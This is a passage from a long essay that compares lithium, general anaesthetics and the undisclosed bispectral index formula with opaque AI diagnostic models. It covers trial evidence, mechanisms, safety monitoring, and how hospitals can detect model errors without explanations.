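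The team judged that 14 patients had clearly improved, 18 had possibly improved and six had not. In some of the 18, the mania might have ended without treatment. Stopping lithium brought the mania back in all who had responded. The 14 include patients from both the open and the placebo-controlled parts, so the result is weaker evidence than a fully randomised trial would have given. The fortnightly switches probably made lithium look less effective than it was, because most of the patients who clearly improved took two to three weeks to do so.

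People who recover from mania usually have further episodes, so psychiatrists also wanted to know whether lithium could prevent them. In 1967 Schou and his colleague Poul Baastrup compared patients' illness before and during lithium treatment and reported far fewer relapses on the drug. Barry Blackwell and Michael Shepherd, of the Maudsley Hospital in London, replied in *The Lancet* in 1968 with "Prophylactic lithium: another therapeutic myth?"

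Comparing patients with their own past can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose episodes come at random, one every two years on average, and a doctor gives the drug only to people who have had at least two in the past two years. Those people will have had about 2.4 episodes each in that time. Over the next two years they will average one, a fall of 58%, even if the drug has no effect.

Blackwell and Shepherd made a similar point with real patients. In an essay for the history network INHN, Blackwell later recalled that they applied Schou's method to 13 patients on the antidepressant imipramine and found results comparable to lithium's. The sample was too small to settle much, and imipramine might have helped those patients, but the objection to the method was sound. Some of lithium's defenders answered it badly. The British psychiatrist William Sargant, for example, wanted colleagues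 to give up "valueless double-blind sampling" and rely on what they saw at the bedside.

The obvious remedy was to switch some patients from lithium to placebo, but the Danish group hesitated. According to a later INHN essay, many of the patients in the open studies had been ill for years and had attempted suicide, and were well for the first time. Baastrup, Schou and colleagues nevertheless ran the trial and published it in 1970. They assigned 84 women who had been on lithium for at least a year either to continue it (45) or to switch to placebo (39), and neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew who was taking which. Within five months, 21 of the 39 women on placebo had relapsed, compared with none of the 45 on lithium.

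The difference is too large to be explained by chance, but two features of the design exaggerate the benefit a new patient can expect. Everyone in the trial had already stayed on lithium for a year, so the trial left out people who had quit because they could not tolerate it or it did not help. Stopping lithium suddenly may also provoke a relapse, so some of the 21 may have fallen ill because of the withdrawal.

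Later trials found a smaller benefit. *Lithium for prevention of mood episodes in bipolar disorders* pools seven placebo-controlled trials with 1,580 participants and puts the risk of a new episode on lithium at 0.66 times the risk on placebo (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82). If 60 of every 100 people on placebo relapsed, about 40 on lithium would. The researchers counted episodes of illness rather than relying on a surrogate endpoint, which is the kind of evidence London asks for.

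### Inositol and GSK-3

The most influential explanation of how lithium works concerns inositol, a sugar-like molecule that nerve cells use in signalling. When a chemical messenger reaches a cell, the cell splits a fatty molecule in its membrane and releases a fragment containing inositol, which carries the signal inside. To rebuild the fatty molecule, the cell has to recover the inositol using an enzyme called inositol monophosphatase. Lithium inhibits this enzyme at around 0.8 millimoles per litre, which is within the range that doctors aim for. The busiest cells need the most inositol, so lithium should quieten overactive cells and have less effect on the rest.

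Belmaker and colleagues spent years testing this theory, at first with encouraging results. Giving rodents inositol reversed some of lithium's effects on their behaviour, and mice bred without the enzyme behaved as if they had received lithium. Later, the group could test ebselen, a newly available compound that inhibits the same enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain. If the theory were right, ebselen should have acted like lithium, but in 2020 the group reported that it did not in key behavioural tests. Inositol also failed as an antidote to lithium poisoning.

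The rival theory is that lithium works by inhibiting glycogen synthase kinase-3 (GSK-3), an enzyme that regulates many other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. Lithium can occupy a site on GSK-3 where magnesium normally binds, which makes the enzyme less active. Valproate, an epilepsy drug that also steadies mood, appeared to inhibit GSK-3 too. But in laboratory tests lithium inhibited the enzyme at about 2.1 millimoles per litre, roughly twice the top of the usual target range, so the effect might be more relevant to lithium poisoning than to treatment. Nobody has yet developed a GSK-3 inhibitor that reaches the brain and is suitable for testing in patients in place of lithium.

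Reviews from 2026 still differ on how lithium works. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* lists inhibition of GSK-3 among its key mechanisms. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* instead attributes the benefit to several actions inside the cell at once, including those on both enzymes. According to *Lithium Therapeutic Functions*, the mechanism is not yet fully understood.

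Belmaker is more sceptical than any of these, pointing out that each generation of researchers has found lithium acting on whatever system was popular at the time. Lithium is a simple ion that affects many cell processes at once, so it may have no single mechanism. If so, a full explanation might be as unwieldy as the description of a neural network, and lithium would be a closer precedent for opaque models than it first appears.

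Patients are worse off because lithium's mechanism is only partly understood. Knowing aspirin's mechanism helped the ISIS-2 investigators choose a dose, but psychiatrists have no laboratory test that predicts who will respond to lithium, so for now patients have to try the drug to find out. In *Glycogen Synthase Kinase-3β (GSK3β)*, Mosbah, Ghabi and colleagues (2026) estimate that about a third of patients do really well on lithium, and they review research on GSK-3 in the hope of finding such a test.

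### Measuring lithium in the blood

Doctors know how lithium enters and leaves the body, and that partial knowledge makes it safe enough to use. In 1951 the Australian researchers Charles Noack and Edward Trautner reported treating 100 patients and measuring lithium in their blood. They used flame photometry, which involves spraying a sample into a flame and measuring the light that lithium gives off.

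Doctors today take blood about 12 hours after the last dose, because the lithium level rises and then falls after each tablet, so results from different times of day are hard to compare. The usual target is 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre. Patients may develop nausea, diarrhoea and a coarse tremor, typically from about 1.5, and above 2.0 they risk confusion, seizures, coma and death. In Schou's 1954 trial, levels ranged from 0.5 to 2.0, so some of his patients were close to serious poisoning.

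A safe dose of lithium may become dangerous, because dehydration, a low-salt diet, kidney disease or a common painkiller such as ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood. RDaSH, a National Health Service trust in England, therefore requires a blood test every three months during the first year of treatment. Birgi and Sachdev (2025), in *The importance of safe lithium plasma monitoring in older people*, want British laboratories to lower the recommended range for older patients.

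The evidence for an exact range of blood levels is weaker than the evidence that lithium works. *What is the optimal serum level for lithium in the maintenance treatment* covers seven studies, five of which assigned patients to different levels at random, but only two adequately described how they did it. In an older trial described in *Lithium and its effects*, lithium controlled mania better than placebo, but patients with higher levels did not respond better. So although a blood level gives good warning of poisoning and can reveal missed doses, it is a poor guide to whether the drug is helping.

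The test also protects patients only if someone acts on the result. Scoop published the New Zealand health commissioner's findings on a man in his seventies whose doctor tested him three times, on schedule. Each result was higher than the last, but the doctor did not act, and the man went to hospital with lithium poisoning.

### A check on a single diagnosis

The blood test measures one patient's lithium level at one time, and doctors know what tends to happen when that level is too high. This makes the test useful even though it does not explain how lithium steadies mood. An accuracy study of a diagnostic model gives an average over many patients, so a doctor looking at one output would like a similar warning when that output may be wrong.

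Many models already give a probability with each diagnosis, but this is a poor substitute for a blood test because the same computation produces the probability and the diagnosis. A network that has learned to rely on a letter printed on X-ray films may give its highest probabilities when the letter points to the wrong diagnosis.

Developers can add software that measures how much a new image differs from the training images and withholds the result if the difference is large. This is closer to a blood lithium test, since it can warn of trouble without explaining the diagnosis. But the warning is less informative, because the model may be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. In Caruana's pneumonia case, such a check would probably not have flagged the patients with asthma, because the training data included many of them.

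A better check is evidence that does not come from the model, such as a biopsy or a doctor's own examination. Chan allows doctors to use an opaque model as a "co-pilot" in this way. The model suggests a diagnosis the doctor had not considered, and the doctor confirms it independently, much as a writer accepts a spelling checker's correction after seeing that it is right. Doctors may gradually stop questioning a model they know to be accurate, so Chan suggests that novices might wait until they have more experience before using one.

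Independent confirmation rules out the cases where the model detects something no doctor can see. It also tends to cover only positive results. In the earlier example of screening 1,000 people, doctors could re-examine the 108 whom the model flagged and find the 99 false alarms. The one missed patient would be among the 892 people it cleared, and few health services would re-examine all of those. A lithium test, by contrast, costs little enough to repeat for everyone who takes the drug.

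### What a doctor knows when prescribing

Chan thinks the lithium precedent fails for a different reason, which is that doctors know more about the grounds for prescribing lithium than about the grounds for an opaque model's recommendation. Without knowing how lithium works, a doctor who prescribes it still knows that the patient has unstable moods, and can look up who took part in the trials and how many of them improved. If people of the patient's age or ethnic group were very rare in the trials, the doctor can decide against the drug. A doctor who follows an opaque model's recommendation has a probability of success but does not know which facts about the patient produced it. Even a list of the ages and ethnic groups in the data would not show whether the model gave those facts any weight. Chan's objection is part of a wider case that doctors owe patients an explanation of their diagnosis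 and treatment.

Chan contrasts the doctor's reasons for choosing lithium with the model's route to its answer, but choosing lithium corresponds to choosing to use the model. A doctor can have good reasons for that too, for instance that the model did well in tests on adults with diabetes and the patient is one.

This answers only part of the objection. A doctor reasons from the patient's symptoms to a lithium prescription, and only the drug's action after that is partly unexplained. With a diagnostic model, the reasoning from symptoms to diagnosis is itself unexplained, so the doctor may have no way of noticing that the model has ignored an important symptom.

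Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can make the check Chan describes without an explanation of the output, by comparing the patient with the people in the model's training data, as they would with the people in a drug trial. If the model does badly on patients unlike those it learned from, they argue, the fault is in the model or its data, and openness about how developers built the model would reveal it. Blackman and Veerapen add that an explanation would not guarantee accuracy in new patients, because a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation.

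This works against Chan's own example. A doctor who would withhold lithium because the trials included hardly anyone of the patient's age can refuse to rely on a model for the same reason, provided its makers publish the ages. However, a trial population should be compared with the group on whom the developers tested the finished model, not with the training data. Doctors need the model's error rates for patients like theirs, because it may have trained on thousands of older women and still be inaccurate for them.

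The answer is weaker when nobody knows which differences matter. Doctors prescribing lithium know to ask about kidneys, salt and other medicines because they understand how the body gets rid of the drug. With an opaque model, the difference that matters may not appear in any table of patient characteristics. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic's example of a model for diabetic retinopathy that had outperformed eye specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting. Comparing the patients' ages and ethnic groups with those in the training data would not have predicted this problem, but testing the model on the hospital's own photographs would have revealed it.

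## General anaesthetics, adopted within months on visible effects

On 16 October 1846 a dentist, William Morton, gave ether to a patient, Gilbert Abbott, in front of doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Abbott breathed the vapour from a glass inhaler with a soaked sponge inside and lay motionless within minutes. The surgeon John Collins Warren then cut a tumour out of Abbott's neck. When he woke, Abbott said he had felt no pain, according to Harvard Medicine Magazine's *What Happens to the Brain Under Anesthesia* (2026).

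The idea of anaesthesia reached Europe within months, according to Gravenstein's *Let No Patient be Harmed by Anesthesia* (1999). By 1 March 1847, surgeons in Paris had operated under ether often enough for doctors to compare the death rate with the rate before ether. *On the Progress of Etherization*, a medical article of the period, reports that nobody still doubted that ether and chloroform could make patients insensible to the most painful operations. Nobody had run a controlled trial. By contrast, nearly four decades passed between Craven's first report on aspirin for heart attacks and the ISIS-2 trial.

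### Why nobody needed a trial

Horace Wells, a dentist in Hartford, Connecticut, came close to the same discovery two years before Morton. Wells knew that soldiers sometimes lose a limb in battle without feeling it, and supposed that any strong excitement of the nerves would prevent pain. Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, seemed a harmless way to excite them. He had a tooth out under the gas and felt nothing. He then tried it on twelve or fifteen other people, and all but one or two felt no pain. But when he demonstrated it to medical students in Boston, someone took the gas bag away too soon, the patient reported some pain, and the audience dismissed it as a fraud. Wells told this story in an 1847 pamphlet, which Vandam (1988) reprints in *Controversies in Anesthesia*.

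The students should have paid more attention to the earlier patients. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, propose a test for deciding when an effect is too large to need a randomised trial. They compare the signal, which is what happens with treatment, with the noise, which is what would have happened anyway:

rate ratio = rate of improvement with treatment ÷ rate of improvement without it.

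They think the treatment very probably works if the ratio is above 10 and the probability of such a difference arising by chance is below 0.01.

Glasziou and colleagues' first example is a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out in less than ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had gone 720 ten-second periods without moving. The success rate is therefore one in one period with treatment and zero in 720 without it, though they count the zero as half a success to avoid dividing by zero. The ratio is 1 ÷ (0.5/720), or 1,440, and the chance that the bead would have come out in that period anyway is 1 in 720. They say a single case probably exaggerates the benefit, because doctors tend to report successes. In a series of 19 children, the technique worked for 15, which they consider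 enough to recommend it.

Wells's results pass the same test. If ten of his twelve patients felt no pain and 100 ordinary extractions all hurt, the ratio of painless rates is (10/12) ÷ (0.5/100), or about 167, counting zero painless extractions as half of one. Even if five of the 100 ordinary patients had felt nothing, the ratio would still be about 17. Ether had a similar advantage, because a person who is awake during an amputation always feels it, so outcomes without ether hardly varied. Glasziou and colleagues list ether among the treatments that doctors rightly accepted without randomised trials.

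The other two drugs fall far below the threshold. In ISIS-2, patients on placebo died 1.26 times as often as those on aspirin, and in the pooled lithium trials, patients on placebo had new episodes about 1.5 times as often as those on lithium. Differences between patients can easily produce ratios of that size. Glasziou and colleagues mention beta-carotene and hormone replacement therapy, for which non-randomised studies suggested ratios of around 2 and badly misled doctors.

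Most diagnostic models would also fall short of a ratio of 10. If specialists miss ten of every 100 diseased patients and a model misses five, the ratio is 2, and the model would have to miss only one to reach 10. A model could pass more easily in a clinic without a specialist, where it might find disease that nobody else would have found. But passing would not show that finding the disease helped the patients.

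### Chloroform deaths

Operations on Abbott and others showed that ether prevented pain, but they could not show how often an anaesthetic kills. Doctors learned this mainly from using chloroform, which they began using about a year after ether because it was more pleasant to breathe and acted quickly.

Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old living near Newcastle, died on 28 January 1848 while having a toenail removed under chloroform. She breathed it from a cloth, and after half a minute her arm went rigid and the surgeon began. She kicked and spluttered, and was dead about two minutes after the start. The physician had no instruments and little idea how to revive her.

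The London doctor John Snow put her first in a list of chloroform deaths published in 1851. Most of the others on the list died during or just before operations as minor as hers, such as pulling a tooth or amputating a finger. In *On the Administration of Chloroform*, Snow argued that counting these cases was enough to prove that the handkerchief, not the inhaler, was the chief cause of death. He may have been right about handkerchiefs, which make the dose hard to control, but the count does not prove it, because if most doctors used handkerchiefs, most deaths would have followed their use even if inhalers were just as dangerous.

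Later lists of chloroform deaths also left out how many people had taken the drug safely. One such list, *Death from Chloroform* (Gibbons, 1869), brought the number of recorded deaths to 188. A German inquiry eventually collected both numbers. For 1893 alone, its *Report of the Collective Investigation Committee on Anæsthesia* (Gurlt, 1895) recorded 32,723 patients who received chloroform and 17 who died, or one in 1,924.

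At that rate, a surgeon who used chloroform on 500 patients had about a 77% chance of never seeing a death from it. That surgeon's experience would have been excellent evidence that chloroform stops pain but almost no evidence that it was safe.

Some doctors hoped to show that anaesthetics reduced deaths overall. The Edinburgh professor James Young Simpson compared over 300 major amputations under anaesthesia with earlier ones, and concluded that fewer patients now died. A speaker in *Discussion on Anæsthesia* accepted that the figures favoured ether but was somewhat unsure about the method. The doubt was reasonable, because once surgery stopped hurting, people may have agreed to it sooner, while they were still fairly strong. The death rate would then have fallen even if ether made no difference to survival.

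Animal experiments did not help much. *An Anglocentric History of Anaesthetics and Analgesics* describes a comparison that Wakley reported in 1848, in which 11 of 32 animals died under ether and 30 of 67 under chloroform. The animals included dogs, rabbits, mice, pigeons and a hedgehog, and only one of the dogs had ether, so the difference could have come from the mix of species. Wakley concluded that chloroform was more dangerous, which turned out to be correct.

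Doctors argued for more than fifty years about whether chloroform killed by stopping the breathing or the heart. In 1911 Goodman Levy settled the question for the sudden deaths by recording the electrical activity of cats' hearts. He showed that chloroform could cause ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers and pumps no blood. This happened under light anaesthesia, and injecting adrenaline readily triggered it. Greener had been very frightened of the chloroform, according to *Anesthesia* (1852), and fear releases adrenaline. Her death therefore fits this explanation, though nobody can now confirm it.

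Levy's result also means that watching the patient could mislead a careful doctor. With chloroform, keeping the patient only lightly unconscious carried its own danger, though it would seem the cautious choice.

### Beecher and Todd's 599,548 anaesthetics

The largest early attempt to measure the risk came a century after Greener's death. *Study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (Beecher and Todd, 1954) covered 599,548 anaesthetics given at ten American university hospitals from 1948 to 1952. Beecher and Todd reviewed the 7,977 deaths among these patients and decided the primary cause of each. About one patient in 75 died, mostly from the disease that had brought them to surgery, and one in 1,560 died from anaesthesia. Anaesthesia killed 2.4 times as many people as polio in 1952, and Beecher and Todd called it a major public health problem.

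Beecher and Todd's most disputed finding was that anaesthetic deaths were six times as common when patients had received a muscle relaxant. *Is lower-dose sugammadex a cost-saving strategy for reversal of deep neuromuscular block?* adds that respiratory failure caused 63% of the deaths. Anaesthetists had used relaxants since 1942. These drugs block the receptors through which nerves make muscles contract, so the patient lies still with less anaesthetic, which is easier on the heart and circulation. But they can also paralyse the muscles used for breathing. *Recent advances in neuromuscular block during anesthesia* explains that if some paralysis remains after the operation, the patient may not get enough air.

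Patients were not randomly assigned to receive relaxants, so those who got them may have been sicker or had more dangerous operations. A ratio of six is slightly below the threshold that Glasziou and colleagues later proposed. For a single other factor to produce the whole difference, it would have to be at least six times as common among patients given relaxants and make death at least six times as likely. A single factor that strong seems unlikely, but several together might produce the difference.

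Many surgeons and anaesthetists responded by banning relaxants. Cullen (1964), in *Halothane*, thought they had overreacted to a correlation that could have had other causes, but had no doubt that anaesthetists were misusing the drugs and that patients were dying as a result. The bans made anaesthetists reconsider their methods. Cullen believed that relaxants then became less dangerous because doctors used them better, although the drugs had not changed.

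Beecher and Todd could find this risk without knowing how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. They needed a record of every death and the total number of patients, and a single anaesthetist could supply neither. A hospital that uses an opaque diagnostic model needs the same two records, and can keep them even if no one can explain the model.

Halothane, a non-flammable anaesthetic introduced in the 1950s, also had a rare harm that early tests on surgical patients did not reveal. Suspicious cases of liver failure appeared only after several years of widespread use. Vandam notes that chloroform, a related chemical, was already known to damage the liver, and that clinicians were slow to accept that halothane could too.

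### The search for a mechanism

The first good clue to how anaesthetics work was a correlation. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient or animal needs. For inhaled drugs the relation is roughly

effective concentration × solubility in oil = constant.

Halothane, for example, is about 160 times as soluble in oil as nitrous oxide and about 140 times as potent. Nerve cell membranes are formed of oily molecules called lipids, so Meyer and Overton supposed that anaesthetics dissolve in the membrane and disturb it until the cell stops working properly.

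In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that the correlation did not require a membrane. They used a purified, lipid-free form of luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. Halothane at the concentrations used in surgery reduced the enzyme's activity by up to half, according to *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects*. Anaesthetics that dissolved better in oil were more potent against the enzyme, just as they were in animals. Proteins have oily pockets, and a drug that dissolves well in oil also fits well in them.

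Human brains contain no luciferase, so the experiment did not identify the target. It did show that evidence that had seemed to favour the lipid theory was equally compatible with a protein theory. The correlation also has exceptions. *Anesthetic Alterations of Collective Terahertz Oscillations in Tubulin Correlate with Clinical Potency* discusses two compounds, F6 and TFMB, that should be anaesthetics by this rule but have no such effect even at much higher doses.

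Researchers then looked for the relevant proteins in the brain. The leading candidate is the GABA-A receptor, a channel in the membrane of nerve cells. When the signalling chemical GABA binds to it, the channel opens and lets in chloride, which makes the cell less likely to fire. Propofol, etomidate and the barbiturates strengthen this effect. Ketamine instead mainly blocks the NMDA receptor, through which nerve cells excite one another. Each group of anaesthetics may therefore have its own mechanism.

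Chemists have also re-examined whether anaesthetics act on membrane lipids. Jepson, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Molecule and Super-Resolution Diffusion Quantification Unveils Reversible Enhancement of Lipid-Membrane Diffusivity*, tracked individual molecules and found that anaesthetics at clinical concentrations make membranes more fluid, to a degree that depends on the drug's potency. They still call the molecular mechanism a mystery. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, also from 2025, concludes that it is unclear which of the known targets matter most. A minority of researchers still look for a single target shared by all the drugs. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* proposes microtubules, the tiny tubes that give cells their shape, partly because one target would explain the correlation between potency and solubility in oil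 more simply than a dozen would.

Researchers agree more about what happens in the brain as a whole. Andrea Luppi and colleagues compared brain activity in humans, macaques, marmosets, mice, zebrafish and roundworms, both awake and under various anaesthetics. Cockerill (2026) reports in *Your Brain Under Anesthesia Behaves Surprisingly Like a Worm's, Scientists Discover* that nerve cells stayed active in all six species, but different regions became less coordinated and earlier activity predicted later activity less well. The comparison identified a brain state common to different drugs, but not the molecular changes that produce it.

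The Boston anaesthetist Emery Brown, who has spent years recording patients' brain waves, thinks the principal mechanisms are now understood. He told Harvard Medicine Magazine that nobody can improve anaesthesia without knowing how it works, but the safety record seems to contradict this. By 1999, according to Gravenstein, deaths from anaesthesia had fallen at least tenfold since the 1950s. Much of the improvement came from equipment, such as fittings that stop staff from attaching the wrong gas cylinder and alarms that sound when a breathing tube comes loose. Engineers needed to know that patients die without oxygen to design this equipment, but not how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Brown's argument is stronger for dosing, because brain-wave patterns differ with the drug, the dose and the patient's age, and several companies sell monitors that use these patterns to estimate the depth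 of unconsciousness.

### How soon a mistake shows

An anaesthetist gives some of the drug, watches the patient, and adjusts the dose. If the patient moves or the pulse races at the first cut, the anaesthetist can respond within seconds. It therefore matters less whether earlier studies included patients of the same age or build, because this patient's reaction soon shows whether the dose is wrong.

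The visible effects of an anaesthetic give good but incomplete feedback. Brown defines general anaesthesia as being unconscious, feeling no pain, forming no memories and not moving, and only the lack of movement is directly visible. A muscle relaxant makes even that sign uninformative, because a paralysed patient cannot move whether conscious or not. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) warns that a patient who doesn't respond during an operation and remembers nothing afterwards may still have experienced something.

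Some diagnostic tasks give feedback almost as fast. If a model flags a blocked artery from a heart tracing, doctors can inject dye into the arteries and see within hours whether one is blocked. If it flags bleeding on a brain scan, a radiologist can check the same scan a few minutes later. The hospital can therefore soon recognise a run of false alarms, though not a run of missed cases.

A missed wrist fracture takes longer to show. The pain continues and the patient seeks care again after a week or two, possibly at a different clinic that never tells the first one. With diabetic retinopathy the delay can be years, because people often see well until the damage is advanced, and cancer screening has a similar delay. By the time the mistake is apparent, the hospital may have used the model on thousands of other people.

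When a general anaesthetic fails, the anaesthetist can tell because the patient is still awake and can say so. A model's wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed, because a patient treated for a disease they don't have will probably stay well, and everyone may conclude that the treatment worked.

Hospitals can get faster feedback by paying specialists to check some of the results. The model in the earlier screening example clears 892 of every 1,000 people and misses one of the ten who are ill. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people a month and specialists re-examine a random 100 of those cleared. They would expect to find one or two missed patients in a year, or about seven if the model's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%. The clinic would probably notice the change within the year, but the model would have missed about 60 people in that time.

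## The bispectral index, an undisclosed formula used to monitor anaesthesia

A paralysed patient who wakes during surgery cannot tell anyone. One or two surgical patients in a thousand later remember part of their operation, and the rate is higher for heart surgery, caesarean sections and operations after serious injuries. Some heard voices, felt pain and tried to move but could not, and some developed post-traumatic stress disorder. A racing pulse or rising blood pressure may indicate that a patient is awake, but neither is a reliable sign.

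In the 1990s the Massachusetts company Aspect Medical Systems introduced a monitor that might give a better warning. Electrodes on the forehead record the brain's electrical activity, and software converts the signal into a single number, the bispectral index. The index is close to 100 in an awake person and close to 0 in someone whose brain shows almost no activity. Anaesthetists aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. Aspect fitted the formula to recorded data and never published it in full, so hospitals have been using an opaque diagnostic model for about thirty years.

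The FDA cleared Aspect Medical Systems' monitor on 8 October 1996 after a 26-day review, according to a copy of the record on Innolitics' website. Aspect used the "substantial equivalence" route, in which a company shows that its device resembles one already on the market. The database entry *A-1000 EEG MONITOR AND A-1050 EEG MONITOR (K963644)* notes that this route typically requires no clinical trials. The index was cleared only as an aid in monitoring "the effects of certain anesthetic agents". Aspect did not present the FDA with a case that the monitor made patients less likely to wake under anaesthesia until its *510(k) SUMMARY* (2003).

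### What the software computes

Aspect disclosed the main ingredients of the index but not the recipe. The software first removes interference from blinking, the heartbeat and the power supply, as *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia* describes. It then calculates four measures:

1. The burst suppression ratio is the share of the past minute in which the signal was almost flat, a sign of very deep anaesthesia.
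2. The QUAZI suppression index also detects flat stretches, but works when electrical interference would spoil the first measure.
3. The relative beta ratio compares the power of fast waves, at 30 to 47 cycles per second, with that of slower waves, at 11 to 20.
4. SynchFastSlow comes from bispectral analysis, a method of testing whether waves of different frequencies keep in step with one another.

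The software combines these measures into one number, giving them different weights at different depths of anaesthesia. *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm* (Lee, Ryu and colleagues, 2019) lists what the company did not disclose: the exact calculation of the QUAZI index, the weights, and the rule for switching between sets of weights.

Aspect's researchers set the weights by defining particular states of anaesthesia and fitting equations to the brain waves recorded in each, not by working from a theory of consciousness. The first version, in 1992, predicted whether a patient would move when the surgeon made the first cut. Developers train a diagnostic model in much the same way, though with far more weights.

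Lee and colleagues tried to reconstruct the formula from its results. They used recordings from 5,427 operations in Seoul, which included more than 31 million readings of the index, and fitted their own equations to data from four-fifths of the patients. For the remaining fifth, the equations were typically off by about 4 points. This was close enough to show roughly what the index responds to, but many different formulas could have fitted the readings equally well.

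In *Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia*, Connor (2022) worked from the formula itself, in machine code copied from a dismantled monitor in earlier work. Connor ran the code on brain waves from 12 surgical patients, traced what each part did, and rewrote it in a readable form. The rewritten program's output was practically identical to the monitor's (a correlation of 0.997), and a simplified 64-line version also matched closely (0.94).

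Connor found that the index depends mainly on waves in the low-gamma band, around 30 to 50 cycles per second, and apparently does not use bispectral analysis, which published reviews had described as its main component. Anaesthetists had therefore used the monitor for a quarter of a century while both the standard account of it and its name were probably wrong.

### Three trials with two different comparisons

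Researchers did not need the formula to test whether the monitor helps patients. The B-Aware trial (2004) enrolled 2,463 adults in several countries who were due to receive muscle relaxants and were at high risk of waking during surgery. Every patient wore the forehead sensor. For a randomly chosen half, the anaesthetist switched on the monitor and adjusted the drugs to keep the index between 40 and 60. The other half had usual care. Interviewers who did not know which group patients were in asked them about memories of the operation within hours of surgery, the next day and a month later.

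Later trials instead compared care guided by the index with care guided by the concentration of anaesthetic gas in patients' breath. The B-Unaware trial, reported in *Anesthesia awareness and the bispectral index* (2008), randomly assigned 2,000 high-risk patients to one or the other. BAG-RECALL, published in 2011, repeated the comparison in about 6,000 patients, with alarms in both groups.

| Trial | Comparison group | Awake, index group | Awake, comparison group |
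|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware | Usual care | 2 of 1,225 | 11 of 1,238 |
| B-Unaware | Exhaled gas kept within a target range | 2 of 967 | 2 of 974 |
| BAG-RECALL | Exhaled gas kept within a target range | 7 of 2,861 | 2 of 2,852 |

In B-Aware the monitor cut the risk of awareness during surgery by 82%, though with so few cases the true reduction could be anywhere from 17% to 98%. One more case in the index group would have raised the probability of getting such a result by chance from 2% to about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. B-Aware calculated that hospitals would have to monitor 138 high-risk patients to prevent one case, at a cost of about $2,200.

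B-Unaware found no difference, but it was too small to detect one. Only two patients in the gas group woke, so even a perfect monitor could not have done convincingly better. In a letter, Kelley, Manberg and Sigl (2008) objected that the trial did not support its recommendation against routine use, and questioned its sample-size calculation. Manberg was not a neutral critic, since Aspect's 2003 filing names him as a vice-president, but the complaint about size was fair. BAG-RECALL was three times as large and still found no advantage for the index, and its small difference in favour of gas could have been due to chance.

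The trials do not really contradict one another, because they compared the index with different kinds of care. B-Aware compared it with care that did not require an alarm for low concentrations of exhaled anaesthetic, while the other two trials compared it with care that included one. The alarm is cheap and uses equipment most operating theatres already have. It catches many of the mistakes that let patients wake, such as an empty vaporiser, because the concentration in exhaled gas shows roughly how much of the drug is reaching the brain.

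*Bispectral index for improving intraoperative awareness and early postoperative recovery in adults* (2019) pools the trials and finds the same pattern. Using the index reduced awareness during surgery from about nine patients per 1,000 to three when compared with relying on clinical signs such as pulse and blood pressure. When it was compared with monitoring anaesthetic in exhaled gas, the rate was one per 1,000 in both groups. The reviewers rated both results as low-certainty evidence because so few patients woke.

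The index may be more useful when the anaesthetist gives only intravenous drugs, as happened with more than 40% of the patients in B-Aware, because gas measurements are no use then. Similarly, a diagnostic model that improves on an unaided doctor may add nothing in a hospital that already has a good blood test for the same disease.

### Awake volunteers with a low index

In an experiment published in 2015, researchers paralysed ten fully awake volunteers with muscle relaxants and gave them no anaesthetic. They kept the relaxants out of one forearm so that each volunteer could still signal with that hand, and attached two versions of the monitor then in use.

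The index fell even though the volunteers' state of consciousness had not changed. It dropped to around 80 at once and fell sharply again a few minutes later, reaching 44 on one monitor and 47 on the other, which are ordinary readings for a patient under surgical anaesthesia. Some volunteers' readings stayed below 60 for several minutes, and the readings did not recover until movement returned. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* gives the typical low points as 66 after the relaxant suxamethonium and 73 after the relaxant rocuronium, so most readings suggested sedation and only some full anaesthesia.

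The explanation is that forehead muscles also produce electrical signals, and these overlap with the fast brain waves on which the index depends. An equation that Lee and colleagues quote from earlier work, for readings between 60 and 100, shows how much this could matter:

index ≈ 95 + 20 × log₁₀(power at 30–47 cycles ÷ power at 11–20 cycles).

Suppose an awake person has equal power in the two bands, which gives an index of 95, and muscle produces nine-tenths of the power in the faster band. A muscle relaxant removes that part, leaving a tenth of the band's original power. The logarithm falls by 1 and the index drops to 75, although the brain's activity has not changed.

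In people who have not had a muscle relaxant, muscle activity is a fair sign of being awake, so a formula fitted to them can be accurate partly because it picks up that activity. A relaxant suppresses the activity even if the patient is awake. The X-ray models that relied on a letter printed on the film had the same weakness, but with the bispectral index, the patients most likely to get a wrong reading are also those who most need the monitor, because they cannot move to show that they are awake.

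Even without the full formula, outsiders could have predicted that paralysis would lower the index. The anaesthetist Ira Rampil had described parts of the computation in 1998, including its frequency bands, and muscles produce signals in the same range. Outsiders could not have calculated the size of the drop without the formula's weights, but they could test for it by experiment. An earlier study had already found the problem in an older version of the monitor.

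The history of a rival monitor, Entropy, suggests that publishing the bispectral index's formula would not by itself have exposed the index's reliance on muscle activity. Entropy's developers described its algorithm in a journal in 2004. Nearly two decades later, researchers ran the volunteers' recorded brain waves through it, and *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* reports that it also needs muscle activity to recognise an awake person. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025) repeated the test on a third device in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, and its reading fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials.

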